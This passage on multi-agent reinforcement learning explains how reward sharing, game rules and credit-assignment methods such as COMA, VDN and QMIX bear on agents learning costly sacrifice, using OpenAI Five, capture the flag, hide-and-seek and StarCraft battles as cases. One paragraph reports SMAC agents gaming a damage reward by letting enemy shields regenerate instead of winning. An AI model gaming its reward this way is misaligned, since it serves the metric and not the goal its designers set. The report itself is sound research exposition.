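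Researchers disagree about how humans came to sometimes help strangers. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) contrasts two explanations. One is the "big mistake" hypothesis, which holds that altruism evolved in small groups through kin selection or reciprocity, and that people still help strangers because they haven't yet evolved to suit life in large societies. A designer who believed this would train agents in small teams of close relatives and hope they mistakenly helped strangers too, but would have little control over how far this altruism extended or how long it lasted under further training.

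The interdependence hypothesis holds that our ancestors had to forage together and helped those they would need as partners later. On this view, human cooperation began in situations like the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each does best by joining in if the others do. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier point out that most research on cooperation among learning agents has instead used social dilemmas. A designer who followed the interdependence hypothesis would give agents tasks that none could do alone, and would at first be training them to cooperate for mutual benefit.

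## Setting the rewards so that tanking pays

In the guard's battle, tanking raised the guard's reward when the two agents split their reward equally, but lowered it by 2 points when each kept its own. A designer can also choose a level of sharing between these two. OpenAI did this when it trained OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight to destroy each other's base. A designer can use OpenAI's formula to calculate how much agents must share before a given sacrifice raises the reward of the agent that makes it.

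### Team spirit and its threshold

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward of agent i as

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is the agent's individual reward, ρ̄ is the average individual reward of the whole team, including agent i, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that OpenAI named "team spirit". At τ = 0 each agent keeps what it earns. At τ = 1 all of them get the same reward, as the guard and the archer did under the equal split.

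Berner and colleagues do not work out when a sacrifice pays, so the threshold below is not theirs, but it follows from their formula in a few steps. In a team of n, an agent's own result counts twice towards its reward, directly with weight 1 − τ and through the average with weight τ/n. A team-mate's result counts only through the average, with weight τ/n. The weight on a team-mate's gain relative to the agent's own loss is therefore

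w = (τ/n) ÷ (1 − τ + τ/n) = τ / (n − (n − 1)τ)

If the tank loses c and its team-mates gain B in total, tanking raises the tank's reward when wB > c. This is Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness. In the guard's battle, n is 2, c is 2 and B is 4, so tanking raises the tank's reward when τ is above ⅔.

Now take a team of five in which the tank loses 1 point and each of its four team-mates gains 0.5. The team as a whole gains 1 point, so its average rises by 0.2. The tank's reward changes by

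(1 − τ)(−1) + τ(0.2) = −1 + 1.2τ

which is positive only if τ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. At any lower value, training removes a behaviour that would earn the team an extra point every time.

| Team spirit (τ) | Weight on team-mates' gain (w) in a team of five | Total gain needed for each point the tank loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
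| 5/6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight rises slowly at first and then steeply as τ increases. In a team of five, a τ of 0.5 makes agents care a sixth as much about each team-mate as about themselves, not half as much as a designer might expect. Making them treat team-mates like full siblings (w = ½) takes a τ of 5/6, and even first cousins (w = ⅛) take about 0.42. Rosseau and colleagues avoid this conversion by setting the weight directly for each pair of agents, which also lets an agent value one partner more than another. Team spirit doesn't allow this because it is a single number for the whole team.

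In a larger team, the same τ gives each team-mate's reward less weight relative to the agent's own, because the average spreads over more members while the agent's own reward keeps its direct weight. At τ = 0.8, w is 0.67 in a team of two, 0.44 in a team of five and 0.29 in a team of ten. Tanking can still pay at a lower τ in a larger team if the sacrifice helps more members. If the tank loses 1 and every team-mate gains 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.83 in a team of five to 0.74 in a team of ten. In a team of three, the tank breaks even only at τ = 1.

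### A bonus for winning

Most team games also reward winning, which can make tanking worthwhile even without reward sharing. Suppose every player on the winning team gets a bonus of 6, and tanking raises the chance of winning by 0.2. The tank then loses 1 point but gains 1.2 on average from the bonus, so it comes out 0.2 ahead even at τ = 0. Team spirit doesn't change the bonus, since the average of five equal bonuses is the same bonus.

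Tanking of this kind is mutual benefit. The tank may die in every game, but over many games it earns more points for itself than if it had hung back. Such tanking therefore fails the individual-reward test, and a team of entirely selfish agents could learn it.

In between, the bonus and team spirit can both contribute to tanking. If tanking raises the chance of winning by only 0.1, the bonus is worth 0.6 to each player. The tank's net loss is then 0.4 and each team-mate gains 1.1, so tanking is worthwhile for the tank once τ is above ⅓. Someone watching the trained agents could not tell how much of the tanking came from the bonus. To find out, the designer could train a second team with the same bonus at τ = 0. If those agents tank just as often, the first team's tanking is no evidence that sharing rewards produced a sacrifice.

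Discounting weakens the bonus if the win comes long after the sacrifice. In a blog post that introduced OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) reports that it raised the discount factor during training, so that a future reward lost half its value with every five minutes of delay instead of every 46 seconds. Even then, an expected bonus of 1.2 that arrives ten minutes later is worth only 0.3 when the tank decides. At τ = 0, a tank that loses 1 point would gain overall only if it did so in about the last 80 seconds of the game. Earlier than that, it needs team spirit or smaller rewards for progress towards winning.

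### Game rules that help

The values of c and B depend on the rules of the game. If every character were equally strong and tough, it would hardly matter which one the enemies attacked first, and a tank would do little to help its team.

Suppose the enemies attack the guard and the archer one at a time and take away 20 health a second. The guard has 200 health and does 5 points of damage a second, while the archer has 100 health and does 20. The pair lasts 15 seconds whichever one the enemies attack first. But if the enemies start with the guard, the archer shoots for all 15 seconds and the pair does 350 points of damage. If they start with the archer, it shoots for only 5 seconds and the pair does 175.

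In this simple model, a team does the most damage when the enemies first attack whichever member has the most health relative to the damage it does per second. If each agent's individual reward is the damage it does, tanking lowers the guard's individual reward by 25 points and raises the archer's by 200. Tanking then increases the guard's overall reward at any τ above 0.22, a much lower threshold than 5/6.

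Healing increases the advantage of tanking. A healer that restores 10 health a second lets the guard survive for 20 seconds instead of 10, but would add only 5 seconds to the archer's life if the enemies attacked the archer. But healing also makes tanking less of a sacrifice, because a guard that gets back 20 health a second never dies and gives up only what it could otherwise have been doing.

None of this works unless the guard can get the enemies to attack it. Enemies that always attack the nearest target are easy to draw away, and a guard can block a narrow passage. Many games give tanks an ability that forces nearby enemies to attack them. Opponents that learn are harder to distract. OpenAI Five, for example, played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and the rest against older versions. If killing the archer first wins more games, an opponent trained this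 way will learn to run past the guard. Tanking will then stop increasing the guard's reward unless the rules give the guard a way to keep the enemy attacking it.

Respawning, which returns a dead character to the game after a wait, makes dying less harmful to a player. A dead hero in Dota 2 loses time and a chance to earn gold, and can sometimes pay to come back at once. In games without respawning, a tank that dies early misses the rest of the game and any reward it could have earned for itself.

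Finally, it is easier to make tanking rewarding if the team can win even if some of its members die. A Dota 2 team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, however many heroes it has lost. In the guard's battle, by contrast, survival was rewarded, and losing that reward was the only drawback of tanking.

### What researchers measured

A researcher could test the threshold by first measuring c and B. Most simulators can run the same battle twice from the same moment, once with the tank stepping forward and once with it hanging back, and the difference between the results gives both values. The researcher could then train teams at several values of τ and see whether tanking becomes common where wB exceeds c, much as sharing did among Waibel and colleagues' robots.

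The best-known team-game systems, most of them from 2018 and 2019, did not come with a test of this kind. Their designers mainly wanted agents that won. The evidence about sacrifice comes from measurements of related behaviour and the impressions of people who watched the games.

| System | Reward | What happens to a beaten agent | Behaviour nearest to sacrifice | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
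| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Individual and team rewards, blended by τ | Loses 1 point and respawns | Giving up territory | Observers' descriptions |
| Capture the flag | Evolved reward for game points, selected by team wins | Respawns | Following a team-mate who has the flag, defending the base | Automatic analysis of play |
| Hide-and-seek | The same reward for the whole team | Its whole team loses a point | Dividing up the work | Count of locked boxes |
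| StarCraft battles | The same reward for the whole team | Out of the battle, with no separate penalty | Using a unit as a decoy | Researchers' description |

### OpenAI Five

Five copies of a neural network with about 159 million parameters controlled the five heroes. Each copy received nearly the same information, plus an input that identified its hero. After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

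OpenAI Five's heroes received both individual and team rewards. A hero lost 1 point for dying and earned points for gaining gold and experience. The team rewards were 5 points for winning, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying an enemy tower, and 6 for destroying a barracks, and every hero on the team received them in full at any value of τ. If we count only the tower and the death, a hero that died to destroy a tower worth 3 points gained 2 points overall, even with no team spirit (τ = 0), so dying for the tower benefited both the hero and its team.

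If we again count only the penalties for death, however, a hero that dies to save one team-mate loses 1 point and spares the team-mate the same loss. The hero breaks even at τ = 1 and is worse off at any lower value. A hero that dies to save two team-mates comes out ahead only if τ is above 5/6, as in the example of the tank. Real fights also involved gold, experience and the chance of winning, so these sums show only the direction of the incentive.

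Heroes grow much stronger over a game and earn larger rewards late on. To keep training from neglecting the early game, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A death after 30 minutes therefore subtracted about 0.22 points, while a win still added 5. This made a late death much more likely to be worthwhile if it helped the team win.

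OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI explained in its blog post that this was to stop the agents "from finding positive-sum situations", in which both teams do well. At τ = 1, hurting an opponent by 1 point was worth as much to a hero as helping a team-mate by 1 point. This suited OpenAI's purpose, since only one team can win. But the aim of the 2022 proposal was to make agents compassionate towards others with different goals, and this reward trains them to hurt anyone on the other team.

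**The team-spirit schedule.** According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the main training run. The blog post gives a rise from 0 to 1, but it describes the system in early June 2018, before the main run began on 30 June. In a second run, called Rerun, they repeated the training with the final version of the game and the software. There τ started at 0.3 and rose to 0.8 after about two weeks, which in a team of five raises the weight on team-mates' gains from 0.08 to 0.44. They planned to go on to 1, but Rerun had already reached the original's level, and they stopped after it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Too much else differed between the two runs for this to show that 0.8 is better than 1.

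Team spirit started low because credit assignment gets harder as agents share more of their reward. With low team spirit, each hero got a clearer signal about its own fighting. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) also presents team spirit mainly as a way to manage credit assignment.

Berner and colleagues tested several values of τ in smaller runs that covered about the first week of training. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scored 0 and the version that beat the champions scored 254. Up to a rating of about 125, agents improved fastest with τ = 0. At ratings of 150 and 175, τ = 0.5 was fastest. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later on, because it matched the reward to their ultimate goal, but these runs ended too early to test that. They measured only skill, so we don't know whether agents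 with more team spirit died for one another more often.

OpenAI came close to running an experiment that could have answered this. It briefly picked one of four values of τ at random for each game and let the agents observe the value, hoping to get some very selfless games and some very selfish ones. It soon decided that this wasn't helping and fixed the input at one value. Had OpenAI continued, it could have taken one trained network, changed only the τ that the network observed, and counted how often heroes risked their lives for team-mates.

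The blog post reports that OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own "safe lane", the route on which a team can most easily collect gold, in exchange for control of the enemy's. Professional players had come to favour the same strategy. The whole team sacrifices territory for a better position, which doesn't show that any hero gave up something for another. Blitz, a professional commentator who had played against the system, said it felt like playing "five selfless players", a useful expert impression of how good teamwork looked from outside.

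Human teams usually give support heroes, whose job is to help stronger team-mates, a low priority for gold and experience. In mid-2018, OpenAI Five gave its supports a lot of both early in the game. As training went on, according to Berner and colleagues, it began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. A weaker hero that leaves gold to a stronger one lowers its own individual reward. At τ = 1, however, the same amount of gold adds the same training reward whichever hero collects it, so agents would learn to give it to the hero that could best use it to win.

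Human support players are used to sacrificing their own gold for the team. The poorest heroes usually buy the items that help everyone, such as wards, which reveal parts of the map. OpenAI Five's agents never had to learn this sacrifice, because a hand-written script decided who should buy such items, using the network's prediction of how each hero would rank in wealth at the end of the game.

Berner and colleagues warn that the system's style of play is hard to analyse rigorously. They noticed, for example, that it seemed to judge precisely when attacking with a badly wounded hero was worth the risk. When such a hero died, an observer could not easily tell whether the system had accepted the death for the team's sake, taken a good risk and been unlucky, or made a mistake.

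One of their tools could have helped. They trained small additional networks to predict what would happen next from the main network's internal state, including whether a hero would soon help to destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower and fell when enemies chased them away. Someone could train a similar network to predict a hero's own death. If it predicted death before the hero stepped forward, and another predicted that team-mates would gain, that would be good evidence that the death was not a mistake, though it would not explain why the hero did it.

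At the 2019 finals, OpenAI also reported that the system had a "rudimentary ability" to play alongside humans, although it had trained only to beat other bots. This tested teamwork with unfamiliar partners who shared its goal of winning the game.

In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all the rewards except the one for winning or losing. Dying then lowered a hero's expected reward only if it made defeat more likely. The agents learned much more slowly but reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above a hand-written bot at about 100. From watching the games, the researchers thought these agents played the early game poorly but had learned to coordinate their fights later in the game. This reward removes every individual reason to avoid a useful sacrifice. It also removes the individual scores that would show who had made one, although a researcher could still calculate them separately.

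### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used selection instead of OpenAI's blended reward. They trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Players try to take the other team's flag while tagging opponents to stop them, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

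Each agent received game points for events such as capturing a flag, and its internal reward function turned those points into the reward it trained on. On a slower timescale, the program replaced weak agents with mutated copies of stronger ones, including their internal reward functions, to raise the chance that an agent's team would win. Agents played with different team-mates from the population, so an agent's record over many games depended on how much it helped whichever team it joined. An agent that won few points itself but helped its team-mates win could therefore spread through the population, provided its internal reward function encouraged that behaviour.

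Agents trained this way were very good at winning. On maps new to both sides, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers who practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours still won only 25% of games. Agents with a hand-tuned reward stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players, and those rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

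Jaderberg and colleagues used an automatic method to sort short stretches of play into types of behaviour and count how often each occurred, which is better evidence than a commentator's impression. The behaviour closest to guarding a team-mate was following one who was carrying the flag, which agents discovered and then abandoned midway through training. Defending the home base was most prominent later in training. A defender has fewer chances to capture a flag, so it may be giving up points of its own to help its team, but the counts do not show how much it lost or how much its team-mates gained. They also do not show whether agents that followed the flag carrier took any attacks on its behalf, though if they did, the behaviour apparently wasn't useful enough to last.

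### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave every member of a team the same reward from the start. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, every hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. Each seeker received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of the game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

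After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders responded by locking the ramps away. Seekers then learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the shelter, so hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues measured the teamwork in this last strategy. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is clear evidence that the hiders divided up the work. But a hider that locks a box improves its own chance of staying out of sight as well as its teammates', so the behaviour counts as mutual benefit.

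The rules gave hiders little reason to tank. In the children's game, one hider might let itself be caught to draw the seeker away from the others. Here, the whole team would lose a point for every step that hider was in view. Even with a completely shared reward, a decoy could help only if being seen briefly kept the whole team hidden for longer afterwards. So the fact that the agents didn't show obvious self-sacrifice isn't evidence that shared reward can't produce it.

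### StarCraft battles

Battles from the strategy game StarCraft II are much closer to the guard's situation. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. Agents have to choose targets together, attack from useful positions and arrange themselves by armour type. They can also make enemies chase them while staying far enough away to take little or no damage, which is called kiting. Kiting draws the enemy's attention as tanking does, but a unit that kites perfectly takes no damage.

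According to *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022), every agent in these battles receives a reward at each step equal to the total damage the team has just done, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. There is no penalty for losing a unit on the agents' own side. A death lowers the team's reward only through the damage the unit would have gone on to do and any effect on the chance of winning. In terms of the blend, τ is 1, so an agent gains from tanking whenever it raises the team's total.

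Some battles also have the unequal roles that make tanking useful. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes one in which the agents control seven marines, two sturdier marauders and a medivac, a unit that heals others and does no damage. The medivac receives the same shared reward as the marines, whereas it would receive nothing for healing if each unit were rewarded only for its own damage.

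In another battle, six melee fighters called zealots face 24 zerglings, small, fast attackers that can surround them. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced an improved version of the benchmark, explains that the zealots have to block a narrow corridor so the enemy cannot attack from all sides. The zealots in front take more of the attacks and protect those behind. But they would also be surrounded in the open, so blocking could be mutual benefit rather than altruism. Measuring each zealot's losses with and without the block would show which it is.

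*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested a training method called MA-Trace on these battles, makes the most direct claim of sacrifice. It reports that the agents learned several techniques of professional players, including "sacrificing a unit to deceive the opponent". Agents also withdrew units that were low on health. The two behaviors can fit together, because when a wounded unit retreats, the enemy will often attack a healthier one, and both survive longer. But the claim about sacrifice describes what the play looked like. It would be stronger with measurements of how often a unit acted as a decoy, how much damage it would otherwise have done, and how much its team gained.

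Even if we measured a unit's sacrifice, it would show only that the unit served the reward, which may differ from what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that exploited SMAC's reward for damage when fighting Protoss units, whose shields regenerate after a pause. The agents let the shields regenerate and attacked again, collecting more reward each time, instead of killing the enemies when they had the chance. A unit that risked its life to keep this cycle going could raise every team-mate's reward without bringing the team closer to winning.

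## Getting agents to discover and learn the sacrifice

Even when the rewards make tanking worthwhile, agents may never learn to do it. The guard first has to tank by chance, and then has to learn from the results that tanking helped. The guard's loss is easy to detect because it loses its points quickly and nearly every time. The benefit comes later and only sometimes, and is mixed up with the effects of everything the guard's team-mates did.

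### How many episodes it takes

Suppose a team wins 50% of its games when the guard hangs back and 55% when it tanks. Each game ends in a win or a loss, so a single result has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the average of n results has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The gain of 0.05 is twice the standard error when n is 400. If the guard tanks in 1% of its games, the program needs about 40,000 games to get 400 in which it tanks.

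An untrained guard may tank in fewer than 1% of attempts. If tanking takes five steps in a row towards the enemy, and the guard takes each one with probability 0.4, it completes all five in about 1% of attempts. If tanking takes ten steps, the rate falls to about one attempt in 10,000.

The figure of 400 assumes that the games are independent, nobody else's behaviour changes, only the final result counts, and the win rate without tanking is already known. If the program had to estimate both rates from equal numbers of games, it would need 800 games with tanking and 800 without. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many games.

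A policy gradient method starts changing the policy before 400 games have been played, so early bad luck can do lasting damage. Suppose tanking loses 1 point and a win is worth 40, so the extra wins are worth 2 points on average. After 100 games with tanking, the standard error of that benefit is also 2 points, so tanking will look like a loss nearly a third of the time. The guard will then tank less often, which leaves fewer results to correct the mistake.

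### When a team-mate has to make use of it

The calculation also assumed that the archer already knew how to use the time the guard bought. Suppose instead that the archer can either shoot or run. If both agents leave at once, both escape. The team's total points are then:

| | Archer shoots | Archer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guard tanks | 5 | 2 |
| Guard hangs back | 3 | 4 |

If the archer shoots with probability q, tanking earns the team 2 + 3q points on average and hanging back earns 4 − q, so tanking is better only if q is above ½. Shooting is better than running only if the guard tanks more than a quarter of the time. If the guard tanks in only 1% of games, the archer therefore learns to run, and the guard then learns to hang back. They settle on 4 points, even though they share the reward fully and could have earned 5 by tanking and shooting.

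Some methods deal with this by discounting early failures. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes several. The simplest ignores any result that would lower an action's estimated value. The guard would then value tanking at 5 and hanging back at 4, the best result of each, and would choose to tank. Another method, leniency, also ignores bad results, but less often as training goes on. These methods work best in games with little randomness, because an agent that ignores its failures will overvalue an action that once went well by luck.

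### Lazy agents

A shared reward gives each agent credit for what its teammates did. An agent that stands still while its teammates win the game gets the same reward they do, so training may reinforce standing still.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem. In their example, two football players share a reward for goals. If one becomes the better scorer, the team does worse when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a single learner to choose two agents' actions. One agent learned something useful, and the other learned to stay out of the way because its exploration lowered the team's reward.

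A guard can become lazy in the same way. Its first attempts at tanking get it killed without helping the team, while a good archer still wins some of the games. This laziness differs from free-riding in a social dilemma, where an agent gains by letting others do the work. In a common-payoff game, a lazy agent loses reward along with everyone else, so its laziness is a learning failure that a better method could fix.

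The problem persists in newer systems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of teams of language models, lists free-riding under shared reward as an open problem, because agents that contribute almost nothing still receive equal credit. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) also calls such agents lazy. One proposed remedy is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member with its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed. The survey questions whether even approximate Shapley values are practical for teams of 100 or more.

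### Difference rewards

A more direct remedy is to ask how much worse the team would have done without the agent's action. The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

where r is the team's reward, s is the situation, a is what all the agents did, a₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i did, and cᵢ is a default action that replaces agent i's own. In the guard's original battle, the team earns 5 points if the guard tanks and 3 if it hangs back. With hanging back as the default, tanking has a difference reward of 2 and hanging back has a difference reward of 0. If a third team-mate elsewhere on the map scores 10 points, both terms rise by 10 and the difference stays the same. The lazy agent no longer earns anything from its team-mates' success.

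For a single decision, any action that raises Dᵢ also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did. But if the program calculates the difference separately at each moment, it can miss the whole benefit of tanking. The guard's step forward brings no immediate benefit, and by the time the archer shoots the last enemy, the guard is already dead, so changing its action would change nothing. To give the guard credit, the program has to replace its step forward and replay the battle to the end.

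Replaying requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, and a separate replay for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, note that such replays are impossible in StarCraft, because of its randomness, and in the real world. The designer also has to choose the default action. If the default is standing still, a guard in a corridor may still block the enemy while taking it. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the "aristocrat utility", which avoids this choice by comparing the agent's action with the average over all the actions it might have taken under its current policy. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions, which also works when actions are quantities such as speed or angle.

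### COMA

Foerster and colleagues' method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients or COMA, replaces the replays with an estimate. During training, a network called a critic sees the whole situation and every agent's action, and estimates the team's expected return, Q. The program then scores agent i's action by its advantage:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′|τᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken, weighted by the probability its policy gives a′ after the observed history τᵢ. The other agents' actions stay fixed. Because Q covers the rest of the episode, it can include benefits that arrive after the guard's death.

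Suppose the archer shoots and the guard tanks with probability 0.01. The average value over the guard's actions is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.02. Tanking then has an advantage of 1.98 and hanging back −0.02, so a single episode in which the guard tanks pushes the policy strongly toward tanking. However, the critic must first learn that tanking is worth 5 from the few episodes in which the guard tanked.

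COMA also doesn't change which behaviour training favours. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the subtracted average doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so it doesn't bias the gradient. It only makes the updates less noisy. If the archer usually runs, tanking is worse on average, and COMA will correctly train the guard to hang back. Foerster and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve, and both agents fleeing is such a policy.

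"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA in StarCraft battles between equal sides, with 35 training runs for each method. Every agent received the same reward, which included the damage the team did minus half the damage it took. The table gives the percentage of battles won at the end of training.

| Battle | Independent learners (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
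|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines a side | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths a side | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots a side | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The method in the middle column used a critic with the same information but compared each action with the overall value of the situation, so the final gain of 4 to 10 percentage points comes from COMA's comparison. Most of the improvement over independent learners came from the central critic. Foerster and colleagues argue that individual rewards often fail to encourage sacrifice, but they measured wins and did not count sacrifices. They also found that the difficulty of exploring together limited larger teams, a problem COMA does not address.

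### Value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues took another route with value-decomposition networks, or VDN. Each agent has its own network that estimates a value from what that agent has seen and done, and the program trains the sum of these values to match the team's return:

Q_total ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

where h is an agent's history of observations. No agent needs a reward of its own. After training, each agent simply picks the action with its own highest value, which also gives the highest sum.

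"Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" compared several agent designs on seven two-player tasks in small grid worlds, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each. Value decomposition did much better than independent or fully centralised learning. But in a task where two agents had to fetch objects through one narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network weights.

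Another of their tasks, Checkers, resembles tanking. One player earns the team 10 points for each apple and loses it 10 for each lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. Lemons block the way to the apples. The team does best if the second player eats those lemons and leaves the apples to its partner. If we count each player's own points as its individual reward, the second player makes a sacrifice. But Sunehag and colleagues compared the methods by team score, which doesn't show how many lemons each player ate.

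VDN fails when the value of a sacrifice depends on what a team-mate does at the same moment. Because VDN sums the agents' values, the gap it learns between tanking and hanging back has to be the same whatever the archer does. In the table of team totals above, the gap is +2 if the archer shoots and −2 if it runs. If both happen equally often, VDN averages the gap to zero, and if the archer usually runs, VDN values tanking below hanging back.

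QMIX is more flexible. It combines the agents' values through a second network, which can take the whole situation into account during training, and requires only that

∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

for every agent i. Raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value, so each agent can still choose for itself. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX beat VDN, COMA and independent learners on the StarCraft benchmark SMAC, especially in the harder battles. With QMIX, the gap between tanking and hanging back can change size with the archer's action, but it can't change from positive to negative. *QMIX* (2018), which introduced the method, acknowledges that it cannot perfectly represent any game in which an agent's best action depends on what others do at the same time step. *QR-MIX* (2020) gives a small example. Two agents earn 12 points if both choose their first action, lose 12 if only one does,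 and otherwise get 0. Neither VDN nor QMIX can learn the choice that earns 12.

More exploration doesn't necessarily help. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives a case in which QMIX picks the wrong combination of actions even after trying every one with unlimited computing power. According to *MAVEN* (2019), the constraint can stop the network from storing the value of the best action while that action still looks bad. So if QMIX agents don't tank, a designer can't conclude that they never tried it.

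The limitation applies when agents choose simultaneously. If the archer can see that the guard is surrounded before deciding whether to shoot, QMIX can first learn that shooting is best in that situation, and then that the guard can bring it about by stepping forward. A designer who wants agents to learn tanking should therefore make it visible to team-mates and give them time to respond.

*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes QMIX's constraint so that the second network can learn any combination, but nothing guarantees that the agents' separate choices will form the best joint one. *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) uses a comparison like COMA's with a critic that is a weighted sum, as in VDN. Its derivation shows that an agent's credit doesn't depend on what the others did at that moment, so the guard would get the same credit for stepping forward whether the archer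 shot or ran.

### Credit that arrives after death

A guard that tanks often dies before its team wins. If the program stops recording the guard's rewards when it dies, the win never enters its return, and tanking looks like a pure loss even when the reward is fully shared. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this the "posthumous credit assignment" problem. The usual solution keeps a dead agent in a dummy state until the episode ends, which makes the networks process meaningless inputs. The paper's method, MA-POCA, instead uses a critic that can handle any number of living agents. It did better than COMA on two standard tasks, and significantly better on tasks in which agents died or joined partway through.

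Two methods credit agents for contributions they make through their teammates. *COSAC* (2026) is for teams whose members act in a fixed order and share one reward. It credits each agent for its direct contribution and its effect on those who act after it. For example, a guard's credit should include the archer's shots. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) uses the agents' individual rewards and a graph of which agents affect which. It estimates the graph by assuming that an agent's own observations reveal its neighbours, which the paper admits is difficult to satisfy in practice.

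### Hidden gifts

Credit assignment is hardest when the recipient cannot see the help. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a task inspired by a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for strangers to use. Two agents share a four-by-four grid with one key and two doors. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 point if both doors open within 150 steps. To earn this bonus, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

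An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it and can earn a point by doing so, so the act is mutually beneficial rather than a sacrifice. This makes it easier to learn than tanking in one respect, because training doesn't have to overcome an immediate loss. But as with tanking, the act brings no benefit until the partner has learned to make use of it.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, running each one ten times for 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. They tested COMA, VDN, QMIX and a plain policy gradient method with a critic. They also tested QTRAN, which is related to VDN but can represent more kinds of game, and MAVEN, which adds better exploration to QMIX. The other three, IPPO, MAPPO and SAF, build on PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

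All nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Malenfant and Richards give the success rates as curves, on an axis marked only up to 6%. The agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN ended up never dropping the key, and stopped opening even their own doors. MAPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. The researchers ruled out several simple explanations:

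- The basic task was not too hard. An agent trained alone by policy gradient or PPO learned to fetch a key and open a door.
- Missing information about the doors was not the cause. Four of the algorithms still failed when agents could observe whether their door was open and whether they held the key.
- The VDN, QMIX and QTRAN agents did drop the key at first. They gave it up during training, so a lack of early exploration cannot be the whole explanation.

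When each agent could observe its own last action, the plain policy gradient agents did much better than random, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. The agents' networks had a memory, so an agent could now connect the collective reward with having dropped the key earlier. Agents that observed their last eight actions did about as well as those that observed one, but shuffling their order reduced success almost to zero.

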